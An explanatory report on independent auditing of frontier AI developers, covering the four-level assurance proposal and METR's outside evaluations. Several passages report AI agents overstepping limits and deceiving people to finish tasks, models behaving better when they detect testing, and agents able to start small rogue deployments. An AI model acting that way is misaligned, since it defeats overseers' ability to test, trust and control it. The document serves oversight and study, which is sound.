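# Independent audits and common safety standards for frontier AI: what they would check, and the precedents in finance, aviation and nuclear inspection

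## What independent audits and safety standards are, and why frontier AI is being asked for both

An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination in which a qualified outside party checks an organisation's claims and compares its practice with a standard. A standard is a written set of requirements or test methods. Banks, aircraft makers and manufacturers of kitchen appliances have been subject to both for decades, but the companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly have not. They have tested their own products, chosen what to publish, and set the terms of outside access. In 2026 governments and several of those companies began to promise independent audits, and a group of states called for common safety standards.

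### The basic terms

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with more than forty authors, sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. It uses capability rather than computing power or spending as the measure because capability is more closely related to risk. A developer is a company that trains such a system or substantially extends what it can do, for instance by training it further or giving it new tools. A hospital that integrates a finished model into its own software is not a developer in this sense.

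Evaluation means measuring or analysing something, such as how often a model writes working attack code or how a company decides that a model is ready for release. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's statement that it ran a certain test before release. An audit uses both to reach a conclusion that outsiders can rely on to a stated degree. So a benchmark score that a university publishes is an evaluation, perhaps a very useful one, but not an audit.

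ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, adds two points that matter for AI. First, the requirements have to exist before the audit starts, because otherwise the auditor does not know what evidence to collect. Second, "verification" applies only to claims about things that have already happened, while "validation" applies to claims about an intended future use. Much of what people want to know about an AI system concerns the future. An auditor can check whether a developer ran certain tests in March, but can at best find it plausible that the model will not help anyone build a weapon.

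### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC classifies checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, the company examines itself. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest in the product, as a customer or a government purchasing agency does. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. An outside consultant who acts for the company and under its control is still performing a first-party check. This rule raises doubts about whether outside evaluations of AI count as third-party, because the developer has usually chosen the evaluator and had a large say in what it tests and publishes.

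The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), an American advocacy group, notes that a developer's own staff, who have direct and privileged access, can check a model thoroughly and leave a trail of documents for later scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues see two weaknesses in self-checking. Developers cannot foresee every way their systems might cause harm, and the company that judges whether a model is safe also wants to release it ahead of its rivals. Customers do not have that conflict of interest, but few have the expertise to check a model, and each would have to repeat the others' work.

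Requiring companies to publish everything would expose trade secrets and information that would help attackers get around a model's safeguards. The usual solution is for an auditor to review the confidential material and publish only a conclusion, which works only if people have reason to trust the auditor.

### How the pieces depend on each other

If a manufacturer wants to sell a coffee maker for use in American offices, a written standard sets out the electrical safety requirements and how to test for them. A private laboratory tests the coffee maker against that standard and, if the machine passes, lets the manufacturer print the laboratory's mark on it. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, decides which laboratories may do this and for which standards. This is a form of accreditation, the formal recognition that a tester or auditor is competent and independent enough for the job.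 Under mutual recognition, one country accepts assessments made under another's authority. IECEE's *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates* describes such a system for electrical products, which saves manufacturers from repeating the tests in every market.

Each piece fails in its own way when it is missing or weak:

- The standard. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC’s of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, imagine a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord and leaves out its heating element. A perfectly honest laboratory could then certify a dangerous pot.
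- The independent tester. Without one, buyers have only the manufacturer's own declaration. Carnahan and Phelps think this acceptable where a fault would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls work well.
- The check on the tester. If anyone could sell a safety mark, manufacturers would have a reason to take their business to the most lenient laboratory. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a mark counts only if the laboratory issued it from a recognised site and for a standard within its recognised scope. Even then OSHA vouches for the laboratory and not for the coffee maker.
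- Follow-up. A manufacturer could pass the test with one heating element and ship another. American rules for radio transmitters deal with this by making certifiers take samples from the supplier or the market and report on them every year.
- Mutual recognition. Its absence costs the coffee-maker company money. An AI developer would pay more dearly, since it might have to open the same secrets to a dozen governments.

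Frontier AI has testers but not much else in this chain. Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit entails. Carnahan and Phelps recommend performance standards, which specify what a product must do but not how it is designed. Their example is a water pipe that must withstand a given pressure, with a method for testing it. The advice suits AI because rules about particular training techniques would soon be out of date. But such standards are hard to write for AI because nobody has an agreed equivalent of the pressure test for a requirement such as "does not deceive its operators".

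Follow-up is also harder for AI than for a coffee maker, which stays the same after it leaves the factory, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

### What an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses a scale of three kinds of access taken from software testing.

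An auditor with black-box access types in requests and reads the answers, much as a customer would. The auditor can check whether the model refuses a given list of a thousand requests for help with a cyberattack, but cannot rule out that an untried request would succeed, because there are far too many possible inputs to test them all.

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to words it did not choose. An auditor can then examine how close the model came to complying when it refused. The auditor still cannot test whether a little extra training would bring back a dangerous skill that the model no longer shows.

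White-box access answers that question because the auditor can examine and retrain the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training produces). But it doesn't show whether the company trained on data it had promised to leave out, or followed its own rules when it decided to release the model. To check those things, the auditor needs access to documents, training records and internal test results, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that access to people matters most, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask can't make progress.

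Developers worry that a copy of the weights could leak. Casper and colleagues propose an intermediate arrangement in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it. This addresses much of the concern, though the developer still has to build and secure a facility for the audit.

Black-box testing can no longer guarantee that a model's answers reflect how it would behave in practice, because models now often recognise that they are being tested, and some behave better when they do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treated black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it was thought to provide that guarantee.

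Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The researchers edited that reasoning and measured how often the model took covert actions (roughly, hidden rule-breaking). When they deleted passages saying it might be in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An outsider with ordinary access could not have run the experiment, because it required changing the model's reasoning midway.

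Reading the model's reasoning is not sufficient either. Anthropic's analysis of internal activity in its model Claude Mythos Preview found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo Research is in the business of evaluating models and so has an interest in wider access, and the figures come from particular models and tests. Still, given these figures, a clean black-box result is evidence that the model behaved well while being tested, but a weaker guide to its other behavior than it seemed in 2024.

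### How companies and outsiders checked frontier AI before 2026

Developers did most of the testing themselves and reported the results in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its abilities and risks. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits, and as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had worked with black-box access and little documentation. Companies had also argued against giving auditors more access. Google, lobbying over the European Union's AI Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code.

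Two years later, outside testing had improved in some respects. Government institutes in Britain and the United States were testing some models before release and finding safety problems that the developers then fixed. But according to Brundage and colleagues in December 2025, most other evaluators had only the access that any user had. Participation was voluntary, contracts were confidential, and some system cards did not name the outside testers. Evaluators got anywhere from no time before release to more than twenty working days. Each test covered only one version of a system, and companies often updated the system without inviting anyone to test it again.

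Brundage and colleagues conclude that private auditors should do most of the work under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. Several of the authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments. The record of the two government institutes suggests that public testers may be able to do more than the proposal assumes, at least where a state will pay for them.

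### Why the demand rose in autumn 2026

Pressure for audits and standards grew over a few months. In June Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable, and gave the threat to cybersecurity as the main example. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by IFP's count, asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models under test had reached outside systems. On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to confirm it. This gave audits a new purpose, since a company has little reason to slow down unless it can tell that its rivals are doing so too. By the end of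 September, 22 political leaders had endorsed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Six companies had also signed a White House accord, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that under it they are to hire external auditors by 31 December.

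The proposals differ a good deal. Brundage and colleagues want audits graded by how much confidence they justify. The White House accord relies on voluntary promises, but Whitford's *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) reported in August that American state and federal lawmakers were already making their own proposals for third-party auditors. The European Union has binding rules and is having technical standards written to support them. The states behind the Call want common standards and perhaps a new international institution. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The other precedents are the auditing of company accounts, the certification of aircraft, and the schemes under which several countries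 accept a single assessment of a medical device or security product.

### Six questions to put to any audit scheme

1. What does the auditor check? It may be a model, the product built around it, or the whole company, including models that only its own staff use. A narrow scope can empty an audit of meaning. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.
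2. Against what? If the developer wrote the yardstick, a clean audit means only that it kept its own promises.
3. With what access? Time and conversations with staff count here as well as access to the model.
4. Who pays, and who chooses the auditor? Money is not the only tie. ISO/IEC separates independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An evaluator who shares an office with the developer's staff could keep the first and lose the second.
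5. Who sees the result? Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. Much then depends on who decides what to cut.
6. What follows from failure? A coffee maker that fails its test gets no mark, and where OSHA requires one, employers may not use the machine. A developer that fails a voluntary audit may suffer nothing worse than embarrassment, and not even that if the report stays private.

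## A proposed frontier AI audit with four levels of assurance

The January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues is the fullest account so far of what an audit of a frontier AI developer would check. Brundage, the lead author, worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024. He published the paper alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit he co-founded. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million by then, some of it from employees of leading AI companies.

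In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes AVERI as a think tank that will write detailed standards, build tools and try out a few pilot audits. It does not plan to become a large audit firm. One of its funders, the AI Underwriting Company, has proposed an insurance standard for AI and would probably gain if insurers began to ask for audits. Two of the company's staff co-wrote the paper. That is a reason to treat the paper's optimistic claims about insurance with some caution, but it has little bearing on the account of what auditors should examine.

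### Four kinds of risk

The proposed audit would cover four categories of risk. Intentional misuse means people using a system to do harm, for instance to run cyberattacks, develop biological weapons or commit fraud. Unintended behaviour means a system doing something neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting critical files. This category also includes loss of human control. Information security covers the theft of model weights or customer data, and sabotage of the models. Emergent social phenomena are harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm.

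Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. The four categories covered everything except incidents with systems that are not frontier AI, such as self-driving cars, and incidents that did little harm. This is a reasonable check, although the list could still miss a kind of harm that has not happened yet. Brundage and colleagues leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they have handed over to AI, to concentrate on harms that follow directly from what a company does or fails to do.

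The list covers more than some existing laws do. Under the paper's interpretation, the AI safety statutes of California and New York do not cover emergent social phenomena, and developers' own policies cover them only in part. An auditor who checked only legal compliance in those states could therefore pass a developer whose chatbot encouraged users to harm themselves.

In each category, the auditor checks whether the developer's claims are true and compares the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. Without this comparison, a developer could pass easily by claiming very little. The paper's example of a trivial claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system".

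### What the auditor would ask to see

The authors divide a developer into three objects of study, and each comes with its own requests:

- Models and systems. The auditor would ask for the released model and also for a version with minimal safeguards, which rarely refuses and so gives a better idea of the worst that the model could do. Other requests would include the standing instructions that the developer gives the model, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the developer's own test results with the questions and scoring rules.
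- Computing hardware. The auditor would want to know how many chips the developer has, who can get at them, and what they have been doing. The main documents are records of training runs and of how the developer divides its computing power between training, research and customers. The auditor can then compare declared use with logged use.
- Governance. This means board minutes, release checklists, incident reports, and the email threads in which staff approved an exception or raised an alarm. It also means interviews, informal conversations with employees and a seat at some meetings.

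Governance evidence helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. A risk assessment a safety team wrote over two months deserves more weight than one a product manager wrote the night before a launch, and the auditor must know who wrote each one and under what pressure to tell them apart.

### Why the authors would audit the whole company

An auditor can be right about what they examined but still give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

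The auditor may look at the wrong system. A developer runs many models at once, including research models, previews for partners, versions for single customers and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor could examine the public chatbot and correctly find it well controlled while the developer's engineers use a stronger, unreleased model that can edit the company's own code.

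The developer may change the configuration after the test without changing the weights, by connecting the model to a new tool, loosening a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model. Any of these changes could make misuse easier, and a test from the month before would not show the added risk.

Safe parts may combine into something unsafe. A model might refuse to write malware when asked outright, but write five harmless-looking components of it in five separate conversations. Conversely, a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls, so testing the model alone can make a company look more dangerous than it is.

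Finally, a developer may protect its product much better than its model weights. Its public service may have secure logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, while its training servers are comparatively exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the public safeguards. According to the paper, at least two frontier AI companies have already had research-related secrets stolen.

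These examples are good evidence that no test of a single model can establish that a company is safe. Auditing the whole company makes auditors less likely to examine the wrong thing, but it also makes precise measurement harder. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and co-author of the paper, calls the problem "a mess", saying that moving from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds more and more sources of variance to the result.

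### The four levels

Because audits will differ in depth, each one would state an AI Assurance Level, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, under the proposal. The level indicates how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, not how safe the developer is, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that the safeguards are terrible. Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, also grades evaluations by depth.

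The levels differ mainly in how far auditors trust the developer to be honest. At the two lower levels, auditors look for mistakes and carelessness, and assume that the developer is not trying to deceive them. They drop that assumption by degrees at the two higher levels. The table describes each level as proposed. Each level includes all the access given at the levels below it.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
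|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box access to several versions, plus the model's written reasoning; control over safety filters; some internal documents; signed statements | Grey-box access; all safeguards removable; samples of training logs; records of compute use; past incidents; interviews across departments | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin; any process or decision; internal safety messages | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; site inspections at short notice; full access for several separately chosen teams |
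| Methods | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attempts to break safeguards; document review | Repeating a sample of the developer's tests; extensive attacks; checks for deliberate underperformance; checks that the tested model is the deployed one | Automated monitoring of models and compute; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks, including destroying sample chips to look for tampering; bounties for whistleblowers; attacks on the verification tools |
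| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware; collusion between several parties | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
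| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Ready (estimate of January 2026) | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, given heavy investment | Possibly late 2027, given heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues propose that every frontier AI developer undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the most advanced ones reach AAL-2 soon. They count the nonprofit evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. They admit that people in some other fields would not call an AAL-1 review an audit, because it is brief and the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value.

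The paper describes its cost figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. The AAL-4 figure looks low, because several independent teams, continuous monitoring and surprise inspections of data centres would be hard to fund with a few million dollars a year, especially if auditors have to compete with AI companies for staff.

### Whether the dates have held

The AAL-2 date depended on investment in standardised methods and in procedures to protect trade secrets. It appears to have passed without either being in general use. In September 2026 Krywko still found no standard for a rigorous audit. The same month, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* described outside evaluations as mostly tests of models through external interfaces before release, which is AAL-1 access. The paper came from GovAI, a research centre several of whose staff had worked on the January proposal.

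Some parts of AAL-2 have since been put into practice. In November OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its internal models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, is to work inside the company for four months, long enough for AAL-2. But according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to and may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Another assessor, Transluce, can use only the models, documents and researchers OpenAI approved in advance.

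AAL-3 would require auditors to have the authority to examine anything and interview everyone relevant, so reaching it by early 2027 now looks very optimistic. There is still a year left to reach AAL-4, but the authors called it infeasible in January and there is little sign that this has changed.

The levels are also based on the assumption that time, depth of access and freedom from the developer's control increase together, but the arrangements of autumn 2026 do not follow that pattern. An embedded evaluator may spend months inside a company, as at the higher levels, and still see only what the company selects. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. This would bring embedded evaluators closer to AAL-3 in one respect but would leave open who controls the scope. Grading such arrangements separately on time, access and independence may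 be more informative than giving them a single number.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer with 100,000 AI chips claims that it carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size last year. The agreed size is 3 million chip-days, or all of its chips working for 30 days. Over a year the chips supply 36.5 million chip-days, so one hidden run of the agreed size would use about 8% of the total. The auditor therefore needs to account for enough of the year's computing to leave less than 3 million chip-days unexplained.

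At AAL-1 the auditor takes almost the whole claim on trust. The auditor receives a signed statement from management and some documents about how the company trains its models, and may notice if the documents contradict the statement. Testing the released model does not help, because the company would not offer a secret model for testing.

At AAL-2 the auditor also gets the company's records of compute use. Suppose they show 14 million chip-days for disclosed training, 15 million for serving customers and 3 million for small experiments. That leaves 4.5 million unexplained, enough for an undisclosed training run. Engineers say that repairs and idle time took up 3 million, and the auditor confirms this in a sample of logs. Only 1.5 million is now unexplained, and the claim looks plausible. But because the company wrote the records, a dishonest developer could have entered a training run as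 customer traffic or left some rented chips off the list.

An AAL-3 auditor would have logs with cryptographic evidence of where they came from. Researchers are also working on "proof of training", which would let the auditor check that a particular model was produced by the computation in the logs. Monitoring software would report what the chips were doing in real time, so a training run recorded as customer traffic should stand out. The auditor could also interview any relevant employee and read internal messages about safety and security. If the remainder is still below 3 million chip-days, the auditor can say with high confidence that no undisclosed run of the agreed size took place. The auditor still has to trust that the monitoring works, that nobody tampered with the chips before delivery, and that the developer has not colluded with, for instance, a cloud company to train a model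 secretly.

AAL-4 deals with those remaining doubts. Several teams that share no tools would check the same claim. Inspectors would visit data centres at short notice and take some chips apart, and employees could collect a bounty for reporting unaccounted-for computing power. AAL-4 is meant for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China, where hardware checks would have to satisfy a party that expects to be cheated. Even then, the verifiers would be relying on the cryptography, and on nobody having found a way round the system that its designers didn't foresee.

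All of this establishes only the claim as written. Our developer could have carried out two secret runs of 2 million chip-days each and still be telling the truth. Brundage and colleagues point out a related problem with limits on a model's initial training, which early regulations used as a threshold. Later stages of training, and the computing power a model uses while answering, have become more important. An auditor could therefore be almost certain that a developer respected a limit that was the wrong one to set.

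### Independence, expiry and reports

The proposed independence rules resemble those for accountants. A lead auditor should own no shares in the developer, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they own. The audit firm should keep audits strictly apart from consulting, and its fee should not depend on the findings. People who move between developers and auditors should observe a waiting period.

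Other professions often treat a client as too important to an audit firm once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. The authors doubt that these limits would suit frontier AI, because there are so few developers. A firm that audited only frontier AI developers would need seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%.

Even an auditor paid a fixed fee may go easy on a developer in the hope of being hired again or keeping access to its models. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small and so risk becoming dependent on the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the money could come from insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator, and for AAL-3 they require someone other than the developer to pay. They do not choose between these options, because there is little evidence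 on how well they work, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. In October, CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) still listed how to fund evaluators among the unanswered questions.

Under the proposal, audit findings would expire. Auditors would fully review slow-changing things such as governance and security once or twice a year, with an extra review after a major release or serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover whatever can change overnight. Each certificate would name the model version, safety settings and form of release it covers. If the developer then gave the model a new tool, the certificate might lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditor had looked again. It is hard to decide which changes are big enough to affect a certificate. Financial auditors can set the threshold as a sum of money, but there is no agreed equivalent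 for a change in a model's abilities.

The audit report would state the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning, in enough detail for a second auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps. It would also list what the auditor did not examine and why. If the developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditing standards already provide. The developer could correct factual errors in a draft, and its objections would go on the record. The auditor would attest that the public summary was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about what to leave out of it.

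### Whether there is anything to audit against

The most common objection is that the science is too young. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative outside the test settings. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, is more cautious than the January proposal. It supports third-party assessment "in appropriate contexts" and expects standards to follow over a longer period. Brundage and colleagues themselves concede that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria exists.

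The objection applies less to some parts of an audit than to others. An auditor does not need a mature science of evaluation to check whether a developer ran the tests it reported, followed its own release procedure, or deployed the model it submitted for testing. An AAL-2 audit could answer many such questions now. Early audits would therefore reveal more about a developer's honesty and diligence than about the safety of its models, and readers could easily mistake a favourable report for evidence that the models are safe.

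AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, fits this pattern. It covers how an evaluation is conducted, for example whether the evaluators disclose who they are, what limits they worked under and what they could publish. It does not set a level of safety for a model to reach. Brundage, whose colleagues helped write it, calls it an early "bronze standard".

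Better standards would bring a risk that auditors just tick boxes. Developers can train their models to do well on a known test without making them safer. But if the rules are loose, developers can shop around for a lenient auditor. Under the proposal, the goals would stay fixed and the methods could change. Auditors would use private tests, choose their own measures and widen the scope when they found something odd.

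The proposal also includes a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The new body could have a second team repeat an audit to see whether it reached the same result, and could withdraw accreditation from poor auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked in November who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. Until such a body exists, the proposal relies on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, most of whom cannot easily tell a good audit from a bad one.

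### Cost and the supply of auditors

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. The European think tank interface calls the cost of assessment minimal for the handful of companies that spend millions or billions on training. On the January estimates, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would add 0.1% to the cost of a billion-dollar training programme. Brundage and colleagues accept that a small company might drop a product because of the cost of an audit, which is one reason for having cheaper levels.

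More money would not quickly produce more auditors, though. The authors estimate that specialised organisations, including public ones, together have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. The authors propose to train academics, accredit individuals by specialty, and let a lead auditor hire experts in fields such as biosecurity. They worry that if the law required audits before there were enough auditors, firms could end up producing many low-quality ones. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the British technology ministry, also lists skills among the main problems of the assurance market.

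The proposal also expects auditors to rely heavily on automation. This had mixed results in an early attempt, when outside researchers investigated OpenAI after a security incident in July 2026. They had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, found the agents' output often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The agents may well improve, but auditors who rely on them will also have to check their work, which will use up some of the time saved.

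### Whom the audit protects

In September, the Center for Democracy and Technology warned of three ways a badly designed system of third-party assessment could fail. Its warnings imply that a useful system should examine the most consequential mechanisms of risk, cover the harms that affect people most, and protect people more than it protects AI companies.

The January proposal does well on the first condition because it covers internal systems, security and decision-making as well as the public model. It does less well on the second. It includes self-harm and emotional dependence, which some laws leave out, but most of its example conclusions concern cyberattacks, release procedures and training runs. An audit of a developer also cannot reveal how an employer uses the finished model to screen job applicants, so the proposal leaves such uses to separate checks in each sector.

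The third condition is the hardest to judge. Brundage and colleagues say one benefit for developers is that an audit could serve as evidence of responsible behaviour in court. That seems fair if the audit was thorough. But a developer could also pay for three weeks of AAL-1 testing and cite the report in court after an accident that such testing could never have predicted. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger, and say that granting a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits would make things worse for almost everyone. Whether the condition holds will depend on how legislators and courts treat a favourable report, which an auditor cannot control.

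### Private or government auditors

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because governments would find it hard to hire specialists, and partly to limit government power over AI. Governments will already regulate the technology and use it for national security. If they also audited it, they would hold a great deal of power over it and could more easily start investigations for political reasons. Under their plan, governments would set minimum rules, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones. Several governments could appoint members to the oversight body's board to prevent any one of them from capturing it.

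The paper's figures weaken the hiring argument. The UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, making it larger than METR and Apollo Research combined. Its American counterpart has far fewer resources. The worry about concentrated power is harder to dismiss, particularly where a government buys AI for its armed forces or wants its own companies to beat their competitors.

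Private auditors cannot force a developer to show them anything. If a developer refuses, the auditor can record the refusal, draw an unfavourable conclusion or resign. A regulator with legal powers could demand the documents, and it would not depend on the developer for its next contract. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raises that dependence as a concern about today's evaluators in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

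Public opinion does not settle whether government or independent experts should test advanced AI. Jefferson Public Radio reports that about three in four Californians in a Carnegie Endowment survey said government should require testing. Polling cited by Brundage and colleagues suggests that Americans prefer independent experts to government testers. The results are compatible, because a government can require an audit without carrying it out.

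The answer may also differ by level. Licensed private firms could probably handle AAL-1 and AAL-2 if the law gave them a right of access. AAL-4 is likely to require government involvement, according to the proposal. Inspectors might need security clearances, and a finding that a rival state had broken an agreement would be of little use unless a government was prepared to act on it.

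## How outside evaluators have checked AI companies so far

Most of what the public has learned from outside checks on frontier AI developers comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies what AI systems can do without human help and whether their developers could lose control of them. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's model evaluations, from GPT-4 and an early Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Until recently, METR typically evaluated a single model around the time of its release. In October 2025 it published a review of one of Anthropic's written safety arguments, and in 2026 it began to assess whole companies and investigate accidents. In October 2026 six of its staff moved into Anthropic's offices.

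### Four companies at once

In February and March 2026 METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, with tools such as a web browser or a command line. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

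Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw text of their reasoning. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR also ran its own tests. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), these included eight open-ended challenges, and a METR researcher spent time inside Anthropic testing the company's monitoring systems.

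METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. On means, it found that agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as the results were easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgment. On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity, the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied.

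METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected the risk to increase within months.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Some of METR's earlier agreements had given companies that right.

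The companies still had a good deal of control. They could remove or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then dropped out.

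METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The four competitors probably wouldn't have taken part otherwise, but a regulator or a large customer might have found the comparisons the most useful part.

### Checking a written argument

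A developer's case that its model is safe depends partly on logic, which an outsider can check without running any tests. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. It reasoned roughly that AI research can serve as an early indicator for other fields because it is the field Anthropic understands best. Anthropic said Opus 4.6 could not replace one of its entry-level researchers, and concluded that the model was not close to automating research in any field that mattered.

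Anthropic's evidence for the second step came mainly from a survey of 16 of its staff, because the model had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds several faults with this survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have looked just as reassuring. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%.

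Five participants had first given a higher answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify what they meant, but did not ask those whose answers implied low risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR also found a gap in the argument. Even if AI cannot do all of a researcher's work, it might speed research up enough to create the same dangers. People could still choose the overall direction while AI ran the experiments and analysed the results.

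METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A pass-or-fail verdict would have hidden this disagreement about the evidence, which matters because evaluators of the next model may not have months of public use to rely on.

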